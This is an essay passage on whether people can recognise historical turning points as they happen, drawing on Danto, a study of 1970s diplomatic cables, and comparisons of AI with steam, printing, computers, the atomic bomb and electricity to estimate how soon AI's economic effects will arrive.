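Danto called this a *narrative sentence*. It refers to at least two events at different times but describes only the earlier one, as van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025). "Jones is planting a prize-winning rose" is another example. A neighbour watching Jones could not yet describe the planting this way, because the prize comes later. Most statements about historical significance have this form. "In 2017 Google researchers described the design behind ChatGPT" is true, but even someone who understood every line of their paper could not have written that sentence at the time.

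The claims about size, lasting influence and remembrance also refer to later events, which haven't happened yet. The claim about pace is different because people can already compare part of AI's development with the records of earlier technologies.

Danto's argument rules out knowing that one's own time is historic, but not forecasting it well. Van den Akker uses Danto's own book as an example. A reader in 1965 might have had sound reasons to predict that it would become a classic. The evidence that it did, such as the new 1985 edition, is of a different kind and did not yet exist. The argument is therefore consistent with people being right 2 percent of the time or 90 percent of the time when they call their own time historic.

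A recent preprint, *What did Danto show?*, argues that this limit also applies outside history and matters little in practice. A biologist watching a population split in two, for example, can't tell whether a new species has begun until many generations later. The preprint also separates two reasons why significance can stay hidden. The future may still be open, as it was in Prague, or the facts may already be there but nobody has the concept needed to see them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils and noticed none of the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that these signs were as plain as those a fire leaves in a burnt-down house.

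The preprint concludes that little follows in practice, since everyone knows that some explanations must wait. That is reasonable for historians, but people deciding in 2026 whether to prepare for AI can't wait. It matters to them which of the two reasons applies, because better thinking could have helped Darwin recognize the glacier but couldn't have helped anyone in 1618 foresee the events of 1648.

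### Two million diplomatic cables

In *Predicting history*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) used data to test Danto's argument. Ideally, one team would rate the importance of every event as it happened, and another would rate the same events a century later. As a substitute, the researchers used the archives of the US State Department, which had stored its cables (messages between Washington and its embassies) electronically since 1973. They included all 1,952,029 cables available for 1973 to 1979, most of which concern routine business such as officials' travel plans and embassy parties.

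The later judgement came from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, an official series in which professional historians publish the documents they consider necessary for a thorough account of American policy. Decades after the events, the historians picked 1,723 of these cables, about one in 1,130.

The researchers measured the judgement made at the time with a score built from 22 labels that diplomats attached to their cables. A "secret" classification raised the score, as did the label "Cherokee", which meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Labels for administrative business lowered it. Two historians who knew the period chose the labels and their weights after reading hundreds of cables.

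The researchers also built a stand-in for the Ideal Chronicler, a machine-learning program that combines many small decision rules. It used far more information than the 22 labels, including the subject tags and the text of each cable, which the researchers had sorted into 500 topics. They trained it on the cables of 1973 to 1978 to learn what kinds of document historians tend to choose, then tested it on the 321,654 cables of 1979, of which the historians had selected 168. For both methods, the researchers flagged every cable that scored above the cut-off that best balanced catching important cables against avoiding false alarms.

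| Result for 1979 | Diplomats' labels | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Selected cables caught (of 168) | 17 | 27 |
| Selected cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| Bayes factor of a flag | 43 | 299 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag. For the diplomats' labels, it was 17 / (17 + 753) = 2.2 percent. *Recall* is the share of items deserving a flag that received one, which was 17 / 168 = 10.1 percent.

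The diplomats flagged 10.1 percent of the cables that historians selected and 753 / 321,486 = 0.234 percent of the others, so a flag has a Bayes factor of 10.1 / 0.234, or about 43, which is strong evidence by the usual standards. But the prior odds that a 1979 cable was selected are only 168 to 321,486, or 1 to 1,914. Multiplying by 43 gives odds of about 1 to 44, which is the same 2.2 percent. Important cables are so rare that nearly all the flags were false alarms, even though the diplomats knew a good deal about what mattered.

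Risi and colleagues showed the effect of rarity by varying the ratio of unimportant to important cables. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect result. The diplomats' labels scored 0.86 at 1 to 1, 0.33 at 50 to 1, 0.24 at 100 to 1, and 0.05 for the full collection. The labels were equally informative in every test, but the score fell because each added unimportant cable was another chance for a false alarm.

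A missing flag is weak evidence that historians will not care about a cable. Of the cables historians selected, 89.9 percent had no flag, compared with 99.8 percent of the rest, a Bayes factor of 0.9. If the people present see nothing special in an event, the odds that historians will later care about it fall by only a tenth. One selected cable, which historians now read as part of the history of gay rights, belonged to a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and administrative, and the trained model gave it the second-lowest score of all the selected cables.

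Some evidence also supports the contemporaries' judgment. Of the ten cables with the highest scores from the diplomats' labels, eight concerned the period's most important events, including the Iranian Revolution, the second treaty limiting strategic arms and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. When diplomats treated something as exceptionally important, they usually had the right subject, even if historians later chose a different document about it. Risi and colleagues also read all 173 of the trained model's false alarms and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct picks. Counting those as correct raises the model's precision from 13.5 to 55 percent, though it would still have missed most of what the historians chose.

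The test may also be unfair to the diplomats, who weren't trying to predict history. They marked a cable "secret" because a leak would do harm, and "Cherokee" because the secretary of state had to read it that day. Nearly all of the 25 highest-scoring false alarms were secret, and the top two reported sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. The historians' selection is also an imperfect standard, because they could not have read two million cables and had no reason to print five cables about the same meeting.

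### From cables to whole eras

MacAskill had to guess how often people wrongly believe that they live at a decisive time, and his guess implied a Bayes factor of at most 100. The diplomats' Bayes factor of 43 was at least measured. If it also applied to the claim that AI is a turning point, it would raise Davidson's prior of 8 percent to 79 percent, and the 0.23 percent prior from counting centuries since the start of farming to 9 percent.

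Neither result is safe to use, because the Bayes factor depends on how readily people call events historic. The labels flagged only one cable in 418. People make such claims far more often in public, and Risi and colleagues found more than 100 uses of "historic moment" a month in a simple web search. Suppose that prominent people call their own time a turning point in half of all ordinary 25-year periods. Even if they also did so in every period that really was one, their saying so now would have a Bayes factor of only 2, which would raise a probability of 8 percent to 15 percent. The figure of one half is invented, and estimating the real one would take a full list of periods and contemporary opinions, which nobody has.

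Whole eras are easier to judge than cables in some ways. A diplomat labelled a cable once, on the day he sent it, whereas people living through an era can revise their opinion for decades as evidence arrives. There are also fewer eras than cables, so true ones are less likely to be lost among false ones. But historians don't agree on where eras begin and end. Some treat the two world wars as separate events and others treat them as one thirty-year war, so even a perfect forecaster would not know which list of eras to predict.

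The historical cases below are useful for seeing which parts of a turning point contemporaries tend to get right. We can't use them to estimate how often people judge their own times correctly, because they are cases people still talk about, and most false alarms are forgotten.

### How contemporaries saw the Industrial Revolution

The leading economists of the early Industrial Revolution thought that lasting growth was impossible. Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo reasoned that food, wool, timber and the charcoal for smelting iron all came from land, which was in fixed supply. To produce more, people had to farm worse land or work the existing land harder, so wages and profits would eventually fall. Ricardo wrote in 1817 that the resulting stagnation would be made "permanent by the laws of nature". The economic historian E. A. Wrigley, writing for VoxEU, calls this an excellent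 argument, and it describes every economy before theirs.

Coal had already begun to make it out of date. By Wrigley's figures, coal supplied half of the energy used in England and Wales in the first decade of the eighteenth century, 61 percent in the 1750s and 79 percent in the first decade of the nineteenth. When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, most of the country's energy no longer came from what grew on its land. Like Darwin in the Welsh valley, Smith lacked a concept he needed to make sense of the evidence. Physicists worked out a general concept of energy only in the 1840s, and without it there was no obvious reason to add up oats, firewood and coal. And until the steam engine turned heat into motion, coal could replace firewood but not horses. According to Wrigley, only the generation of Karl Marx fully understood that output could go on rising.

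People who were not economic theorists noticed much more. *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) quotes the journalist William Combe, who wrote in 1789 that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". In 1812 the poet Robert Southey blamed machinery for a "tremendous change" in the lives of all classes over forty years. Two years later the statistician Patrick Colquhoun declared that the speed of progress in manufactures "exceeds all credibility". So by 1814 contemporaries had accepted that manufacturing was progressing quickly, and Southey was already complaining about the size of the effects.

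They still couldn't tell whether it would last. Britain had been at war with France for most of the years since 1793, and when the economy slumped after the peace of 1815, many feared that the boom had been a product of the war. Sceptics and enthusiasts in 1818 were looking at the same mills, and only the recovery of the early 1820s settled their dispute. In 1824 William Huskisson, the minister for trade, told Parliament that he knew of nothing in the history of commerce to compare with the rise of cotton. He and the prime minister backed a campaign that year to put a statue of James Watt in Westminster Abbey, an honour no inventor had received before.

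The name "industrial revolution" came later still. Friedrich Engels took it from writers on the Continent and applied it to England in 1845, 69 years after Watt's improved engine went to work. Arnold Toynbee's lectures, which did not appear until 1884, made the industrial revolution the standard account. Hardy warns that this account is selective, because it fits Manchester, with its cotton mills, much better than Birmingham, where industry was older and developed more gradually. Free traders liked the story because cotton had grown without protection, and reformers liked it because the mills showed what factory work did to people. Later writers with causes to promote therefore partly created the turning point that Smith is supposed to have missed.

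### Turning points that people recognised at once

Risi and colleagues name four events that people hailed as historic immediately and still regard that way: Einstein's special relativity, the double helix of DNA, the Moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall. The last two are good examples, but the first two are doubtful. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and stayed at the Swiss patent office until 1909. The historian Robert Olby, in *Quiet debut for the double helix* (2003), found that scientists' response to the structure in 1953 was muted. Even researchers studying how people misjudge the events of their own time can remember a discovery's reception as more enthusiastic than it was.

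The atomic bomb is perhaps the clearest case of people recognising a turning point as it happened. On 6 August 1945, the day the United States bombed Hiroshima, President Truman described the weapon as "a harnessing of the basic power of the universe". Within two weeks the American editor Norman Cousins published an essay called *Modern Man Is Obsolete*. The bombing still ranked first in 1999, when the Newseum, an American museum of journalism, asked journalists and scholars to rank the century's news stories. They placed the Moon landing second and the Wright brothers' first powered flight, in December 1903, fourth. Few newspapers had reported that flight at the time, and some of those had garbled the story.

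Events that people recognise at once are usually sudden, visible and easy to understand without an expert, like the destruction of Hiroshima or the fall of the Berlin Wall. Technical papers seldom fit that description, and neither did the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted twelve seconds and had five witnesses. AI has had both kinds of event. Millions of people noticed ChatGPT within weeks, but few outside the field noticed the transformer paper five years earlier.

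People can also recognize immediately that an event is historic without knowing all the reasons why. Viewers around the world understood on the night of 9 November 1989 that the opening of the Berlin Wall was historic, but much of its present meaning comes from the end of the Soviet Union two years later. *Bound to Happen* (Mukharji and Zeckhauser, 2019) gives the Soviet Union's end as an example of an outcome that people had not contemplated beforehand. The bomb's meaning may also change. Mukharji and Zeckhauser point out that the Cold War passed without any major direct clash between American and Soviet forces, and that historians would have written a very different account if one had occurred.

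### Ages that people announced too early

People were right about the atomic bomb but largely wrong about the atomic age they expected to follow it. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at under a fifth in the 1990s and has since fallen to about a tenth. Expectations for the space age were also partly wrong. In 1969, weeks after the first Moon landing, a task group under Vice President Spiro Agnew described how astronauts could reach Mars in the 1980s. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody walked on it again in the following half-century. Space technology did change daily life, but mainly through satellites used for weather forecasting, navigation and phone calls rather than through human spaceflight.

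AI has its own record of premature announcements. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a machine called the perceptron to one day walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill found that AI researchers had not delivered what they promised, and the British government cut funding for the field. Funding and confidence returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but had fallen again by the early 1990s.

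Those who call AI a turning point today can answer that Simon was forecasting abilities no machine had, whereas current systems already complete long programming jobs. That difference separates the present less clearly from the 1980s, when expert systems were also working products. The computer maker Digital Equipment saved millions of dollars a year by using one called XCON to configure customers' orders. But expert systems were costly to maintain and failed outside their narrow subjects, and their early usefulness did not lead to general systems. A stronger reply is that today's models handle many subjects with one method, which expert systems never did. Two failed booms are also a small sample, and they are better evidence against forecasts that give dates than against the claim that AI will eventually matter a great deal.

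The perceptron also shows how later events can change the significance of a false alarm. It was an early neural network, the type of program from which today's language models descend. In 1975 it looked like a hyped machine that had led nowhere, but we can now accurately say that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an ancestor of ChatGPT in 1958. The Navy's forecast was still bad, and the researchers who gave up on neural networks in the 1970s had reasonable grounds for doing so.

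### Li Si and the end of history

Li Si's "one moment in ten thousand ages" counts partly as a recognised turning point and partly as a false one. By 221 BC the king of Qin had followed his advice, conquered the rival states and taken a new title, usually translated as "emperor". His officials then claimed much more than Li Si's advice had. In *The Messianic Emperor*, Pines quotes an inscription they carved on Mount Yi, "Warfare will not arise again!", and argues that they were announcing the end of history. The emperor decreed that his successors be numbered Second Generation, Third Generation and so on, for ten thousand generations.

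He died in 210 BC, and under the Second Generation the empire collapsed within months. Most of the conquered states reappeared. In 202 BC a rebel commander, Liu Bang, reunited the country and founded the Han dynasty. Unification was supposed to be a once in ten thousand ages event, but it had happened again after nineteen years. Liu Bang kept the imperial title and most of Qin's institutions, and China's rulers used that title for more than 2,100 years afterward. Qin's leaders were wrong about peace and about their own dynasty, but they would have been right to make a strong claim about their lasting influence.

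They also had political reasons to make their claims, regardless of the evidence. Pines suggests that conquered people might accept Qin's laws, coins and script more easily as the start of a new age than as foreign rule, and that a ruler who had saved the world did not have to defer to his advisers. Later judgments of Qin also varied. Many Chinese scholars from the second century BC onwards treated it as an aberration, while historians of its institutions stressed how much it shared with the dynasties before and after it.

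### What later publics remember

The claim about remembrance is partly about what the general public remembers. In 1985 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked a national sample of about 1,400 Americans to name one or two especially important national or world events or changes of the previous fifty years. *Generations and Collective Memories* (1989) reports that they named the Second World War and the Vietnam War most often, with computers far down the list. People tended to name things that had happened when they were in their teens or early twenties. Those who had been that age during the Second World War were especially likely to name it, and the next generation was especially likely to name Vietnam.

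If that pattern holds, AI is more likely to be seen as a turning point in 2060, whatever its effects. People who are 15 to 25 years old in 2026 will then be 49 to 59, when many of them will be running schools, newspapers and publishing houses. They may remember the 2020s as a turning point because they were young at the time. The proposed test of whether AI will be remembered as a turning point is to check world history textbooks in 2060. The test would be sounder if someone repeated it in 2100.

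An event with enormous effects can also fade from public memory. The influenza of 1918 and 1919 killed about 50 million people, several times as many as died in battle in the First World War, yet it left so little trace in American culture that the historian Alfred Crosby called his book on it *America's Forgotten Pandemic*. A disease or technology that spreads through millions of households gives people less to commemorate than a war, which has leaders, dates and an outcome.

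### Hindsight

Anyone who studies past turning points already knows how they came out, and that knowledge changes how they see the evidence. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. After the visits, they asked the students to recall their estimates. When students believed an outcome had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

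Professional historians make a related mistake, which Mukharji and Zeckhauser call *explanation bias*: tracing a clear line of causes to an outcome that looked very uncertain beforehand. Almost nobody predicted the financial crisis of 2008, but afterwards many people confidently blamed it on greed, deregulation, property speculation or panic, all of which are common in years without a global crisis. Mukharji and Zeckhauser also cite the historian Eric Hobsbawm, whose account of the Spanish-American War of 1898 puts Theodore Roosevelt at the head of America's ruling elite. Roosevelt was assistant secretary of the navy at the time. Hobsbawm seems to have overstated his position because he knew that Roosevelt would become president three years later.

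The bias affects the cases used to judge AI. Smith and Ricardo seem blind only because readers know about the coal-powered growth of the following century. Their critics seldom ask how many other promising economies had grown for a while and then stalled, as the two economists expected. The bias also makes the early years of successful technologies look more promising than they were, so comparing AI in 2026 with electricity "at the same stage" is harder than it sounds.

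Mukharji and Zeckhauser advise historians to set out what people knew at the time, which futures they thought possible, and how well rival explanations fit. Historians need records from the time to do this, because participants revise their own memories. In his memoir of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy presented himself as an important voice for restraint, and his biographer Arthur Schlesinger supported that version from Kennedy's private papers. The White House tapes, released years later, contradicted both accounts. In 2040, people who want to know how uncertain AI's future was in 2026 will learn more from dated, written forecasts with probabilities than from anyone's recollection.

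## Choosing a historical comparison and finding where it fails

Most arguments about AI's future effects rest on a comparison with an earlier technology. Such a comparison can lead people to expect things that happened with the earlier technology but have no counterpart in AI. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, collected examples of similar mistakes in *Thinking in Time* (1986). In one, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu in February 1976, and American health officials thought of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford asked for enough vaccine for every American. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme in December because some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed a paralysing nerve disease.

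Neustadt and May advise writing down the likenesses and the differences before relying on a comparison. In 1976 the differences would have included antibiotics, which doctors lacked in 1918 when bacterial pneumonia killed many flu patients, and the absence of a world war packing soldiers into camps. Their two lists form the second step of this procedure:

1. Name the feature you are comparing, such as how long the effects took to arrive.
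2. List the likenesses and differences that bear on that feature.
3. State what the comparison predicts, with a date or a quantity.
4. Find another comparison that fits about as well and predicts something else.

A historical comparison starts with the feature being compared, because AI may resemble one past technology in how long its effects take to appear and another in who gains from it or how far governments can steer it.

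### Steam

James Watt patented his engine in 1769, seven years before it entered use. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) calculated how much steam added to the yearly growth of British output per worker, including both the growth in steam engines and railways per worker and the fall in their running costs.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
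|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed most to British growth between 81 and 101 years after the patent. That probably explains why this working paper puts the delay at about 80 years, while the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts the peak at about 100. Computing added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and 1990, nearly twice steam's highest contribution, yet during those years Robert Solow could not find computers in the productivity statistics. Crafts writes, "Perhaps the true paradox is that so much was expected of ICT" (information and communications technology). His figures leave out any indirect benefits and don't show how fast Britain would have grown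 without steam.

Steam was slow mainly because the early engines were poor. A Lancashire mill paid about £20 a year for one horsepower of steam in both 1800 and 1830, and for many jobs a water wheel was cheaper. High-pressure engines burned far less coal, but textile mills could not use them economically until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s, and physicists did not explain why high pressure worked until around 1850. The yearly cost then fell to £8 by 1870. The price of steam power therefore took seventy years to fall by 60 percent, whereas Altman says the price of a given level of AI falls by about 90 percent a year. Since poor engines were the main cause of steam's delay and AI is getting cheaper so much faster, steam's 80 years are a poor guide to how long AI will take. But two thirds of steam's peak contribution came from railways, which depended on decades of improvement to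 the engine, and AI's largest gains may also come from products that nobody can build yet.

Steam is a grim precedent for who gains from a new technology. Kishtainy describes the hand-loom weavers of mid-nineteenth-century Manchester, many of whom worked 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. Pay in general caught up only later, as new kinds of work such as engineering increased the demand for labour. The British government did little to speed this up. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, 64 years after Watt's patent, to enforce limits on children's hours. Kishtainy thinks today's governments have much better tools but are leaving AI's direction largely to companies.

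### The printing press

People who compare AI with the printing press are usually thinking of the press's effect on ideas more than on output. Johannes Gutenberg finished his Bible around 1455. Martin Luther issued his Ninety-five Theses in 1517, 62 years later, and printers quickly spread a quarrel that had begun among theologians. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, credits the press with helping to start the Reformation and the first scientific communities, and notes that its spread and its regulation both took decades.

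Economists have found very little effect of the printing press on national output. However, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar reported in 2011 that cities with an early press grew considerably faster in the sixteenth century than similar cities without one. If AI resembles the press, most of its effect won't show up in productivity figures, and oliviahelens is right to look for it elsewhere.

The 62-year delay probably doesn't apply to AI. Most Europeans in 1455 could not read, so printers had to wait for an audience. AI companies can already reach billions of literate people who own phones. The internet is a useful second comparison. It also cut the cost of spreading ideas to almost nothing, and changed news and shopping within about twenty years.

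Gutenberg lost his equipment to his creditor, Johann Fust, after a lawsuit in 1455. Later printers, readers and pamphleteers gained far more from the press than its inventor did. This suggests that the leading AI laboratories will not necessarily end up with the profits from AI.

Governments found printing hard to control. The pope issued a general index of forbidden books in 1559, but printers in Protestant cities could ignore it. The Ottoman sultans kept control by doing without the technology, and did not license a press for books in Turkish until 1727. Governments face a similar choice between accepting limited control and doing without the technology when it comes to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run.

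### Computers and the internet

Computers are the past technology most similar to AI. Intel sold the first microprocessor in 1971. American output per hour grew 1.54 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and 2.43 percent a year from 1996 to 2001, according to estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that Crafts reprints. Computing's contribution rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points between those periods, which accounts for the whole increase. The faster growth began 25 years after the microprocessor, or 45 years after the commercial computers of 1951, and faded after about 2004.

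David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, gives a reason for the delay that fits chatbots well. In the 1970s companies bought machines built for one job, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. The personal computer replaced them in the mid-1980s because it was more flexible, but employees had to work out what to do with it. Producing a business letter came to involve style sheets, file servers, backup rules and technical support. Owning a PC could cost a company ten times its purchase price. Documents looked better, but people worked together much as before.

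Employees face the same problem with a general-purpose chatbot. If the comparison holds, gains should be small where people use AI as they please, and larger where a firm rebuilds a whole task around it, such as settling an insurance claim. The main difference is that a chatbot takes instructions in ordinary language, which should make it easier to learn.

The gains from computing were uneven. Kishtainy observes that real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late twentieth century despite higher productivity. Makrehchi finds the same unevenness in personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, where use spreads widely while a few companies dominate production.

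Governments had the most influence over the internet when they were paying for it. The US Defense Department funded the network that opened in 1969 and grew into the internet, so officials and the researchers they supported could shape its design. Once companies took over, governments mostly reacted to what those companies built. Private money has funded most AI development since the current boom began, so governments have already missed the easiest time to influence it.

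### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb had the shortest delay of the five. Two chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, the US Army took charge of the bomb programme in 1942, and American airmen dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, but the bomb had only one customer, and factories didn't have to be reorganised before it could be used. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's economic effects to come slowly, argued in May 2026 that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm with it. The bomb may therefore be the better guide to how soon AI's dangers will arrive, even if electricity is the better guide to its economic benefits.

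The Princeton scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with nuclear weapons on government control. Limiting the spread of those weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the core techniques are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. Advanced chips could count as a bottleneck, because few companies can make them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept export controls on chips as a modest way to keep a national lead but think they do much less to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. They would rather spend on society's defences. Thompson agrees with them that AI's effect on jobs will be slow but disagrees about the dangers. He thinks AI's risks can emerge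 without warning, even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action.

The White House has linked its AI programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. The economic historian Adam Tooze attacked the comparison in an October 2026 *Financial Times* article, which *Al Bayan* published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (Tooze, 2026). He points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation. Danger on the scale that people in Silicon Valley now discuss arrived only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s.

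Tooze's main objection is about who pays and who is in charge. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy. The United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, according to a Brookings study he cites. Private contractors received much of that money and worked to keep Washington alarmed, but the state was in charge. AI came out of the business of search engines and advertising. Large technology companies first paid for it with their own cash and now depend on Wall Street. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential risk, listeners suspect them of seeking rules that would protect their market position.

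In his newsletter, Tooze cites his colleague Esteban Actis, who wrote that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, but that stopping the AI boom in 2026 would bring down the US economy. That argument applies to a sudden stop, and a government that slowed AI over several years, or set safety rules without slowing it, would do less economic damage. Still, Tooze is right about the difference that matters here, which is that the US government controlled the bomb programme in 1942 because it owned the programme, and it does not own the AI companies.

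### Electricity, worked through in full

When economists explain why a powerful technology has not yet raised productivity, they most often compare it to electricity. Paul David made the comparison famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator), his 1990 answer to Solow's puzzle. The relevant feature is the time between the first commercial supply of electricity and a clear rise in productivity growth.

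In a nineteenth-century American factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, every shaft turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

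Factories probably began driving machines with electricity in 1883, but for years their owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the overhead shafts. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. Engineers then began to give each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, and finally put a motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive. In *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau summarises David's argument and explains that, without the overhead shafts, a factory could be a lighter, single-storey building with its machines in the order of the work.

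Electric motors supplied less than half a percent of the mechanical power in American factories at the end of the 1880s, about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. Their share passed 50 percent only in the 1920s, according to David, and reached 78 percent in 1929, according to Devine. Output per hour in manufacturing grew 1.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1919 and 5.6 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, based on the index that Devine reprints.

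The next step is to list the likenesses and differences that bear on delay.

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| Early users fit the technology into old routines. Factories ran the old shafts with a motor, and offices now write the old reports with a chatbot. | The real price of electric power fell 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902 and 10 percent a year at its fastest, from 1912 to 1920. The price of a given level of AI falls about 90 percent a year by Altman's estimate. |
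| Large gains require retraining and reorganisation, which national accounts do not record as investment. | Motors needed new wiring and often new buildings. AI reaches firms through computers they already own. |
| Adoption began where one advantage was decisive: clean, steady power for printing and textiles, easily tested output for programming. | A motor could not help to redesign the factory. AI can write software and plans for its own adoption. |
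| The technology is useful in most industries. | A motor did the same thing every time. AI makes mistakes that somebody has to catch. |

The gap in prices is an old objection to such comparisons. In 1998 the economist Jack Triplett argued that computer prices were falling so much faster than electricity prices had that the history of electricity was little help in predicting the timing. David disputed the figures, but his better reply was that the speed at which electricity transformed industry had depended on how hard it was to change everything connected to the machines, not on price. If he is right, cheaper AI will shorten the delay only a little. AI also differs from electricity in how firms install it and in whether it can help with its own adoption, and those differences matter more.

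David also divides the history into two periods, which helps with the prediction. Edison opened his first central stations in 1881, but engineers had the main parts of a general electricity supply in place only around 1903. The first 22 of the 40 years were therefore largely a period of invention, and the other 18 went mostly into wiring and rebuilding. The division is rough, since many factories began rebuilding before 1903. The table counts AI's years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

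| Version of the comparison | Delay | Productivity surge begins |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, unchanged | 40 years | 2062 |
| Computers, counted from the microprocessor | 25 years | 2047 |
| Electricity, with invention ten times faster | 2.2 + 18 = 20.2 years | early 2043 |
| Electricity, with invention and rebuilding ten times faster | 4 years | end of 2026 |

Making invention ten times faster only halves the delay, because the rebuilding still takes 18 years. AI would have to speed up the rebuilding as well to produce a surge in the 2020s.

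The comparison also implies a size for the surge. Growth in manufacturing output per hour rose by 4.4 percentage points in the 1920s, and manufacturing produced roughly a quarter of American output, so the direct effect on the whole economy was about one extra point of growth a year for a decade. An AI boom of that size would confirm the claim that AI is as big as electricity, but would fall far short of the 8.9 percent a year needed to match the Industrial Revolution in twelve years. Electricity may not explain the whole 1920s surge. Productivity growth rose in nearly every branch of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause, but David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation.

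American factory owners gained. Their factories made 64 percent more goods in 1929 than in 1919 with 5 percent fewer hours of work, and they got about 50 percent more out of each unit of capital. Governments had some influence over how fast electricity spread and a lot over whom it reached. Britain did not set up a board to build a national grid until 1926. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American farms still had no electricity, but most got it within twenty years after the federal government began offering cheap loans for rural lines.

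David warned against relying too heavily on his own analogy between electricity and computers. He had found that the share of factory power supplied by secondary motors, which drove machines on the factory floor, grew by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services from business equipment by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. He thought such matches were more likely to be coincidence than a sign of the same causes. In his view, the history of electricity showed in 1990 that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge must come.

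We can make the same point about AI with a Bayes factor. Thompson and the two Princeton scientists agree that by May 2026 American economic growth was still about average and unemployment was below 5 percent. The chance of seeing no surge after less than four years is close to 1 whether AI is another electricity or a disappointment like expert systems. The Bayes factor is therefore about 1, so the missing surge doesn't help us decide between them. It is evidence against the version in which both invention and rebuilding go ten times faster. If that version gave an even chance of a visible surge by now, its odds have fallen by half.

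### Slow diffusion or automated research

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, slowed by regulation and the time it takes to adapt. They therefore doubt forecasts that office employment will suddenly collapse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, because it can do research. An AI system that does the work of scientists can speed up invention in every field, including AI itself.

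The history of steam supports MacAskill and Moorhouse more than Narayanan and Kapoor, even though people usually cite it to show that new technologies take a long time to have an effect. Crafts attributes the long delay in steam's effects to the time people needed to understand what it could do when science was still primitive. Britain was waiting for better engines, and faster research would have produced them sooner. Electricity fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better, because good motors were on sale for decades before most factory owners had rebuilt their plants around them.

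Mathematics provides the clearest evidence from 2026. AI has proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and other problems of similar stature. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) reports a mixture of fascination and unease among mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, where normally there would just be excitement. These proofs show that MacAskill and Moorhouse are right on one point, that AI can do original research at the highest level.

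This affects the rest of the argument less. Mathematics is unusually easy to speed up because a proof, unlike a new drug or battery, needs no factory, customers or safety trial. Even in mathematics, people's habits are changing more slowly than the results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published Braverman's essay on his blog and introduced it by advertising a survey on how one of their field's two main conferences should adapt to machines that prove theorems better than people. The proofs came first and the reorganisation has barely begun, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

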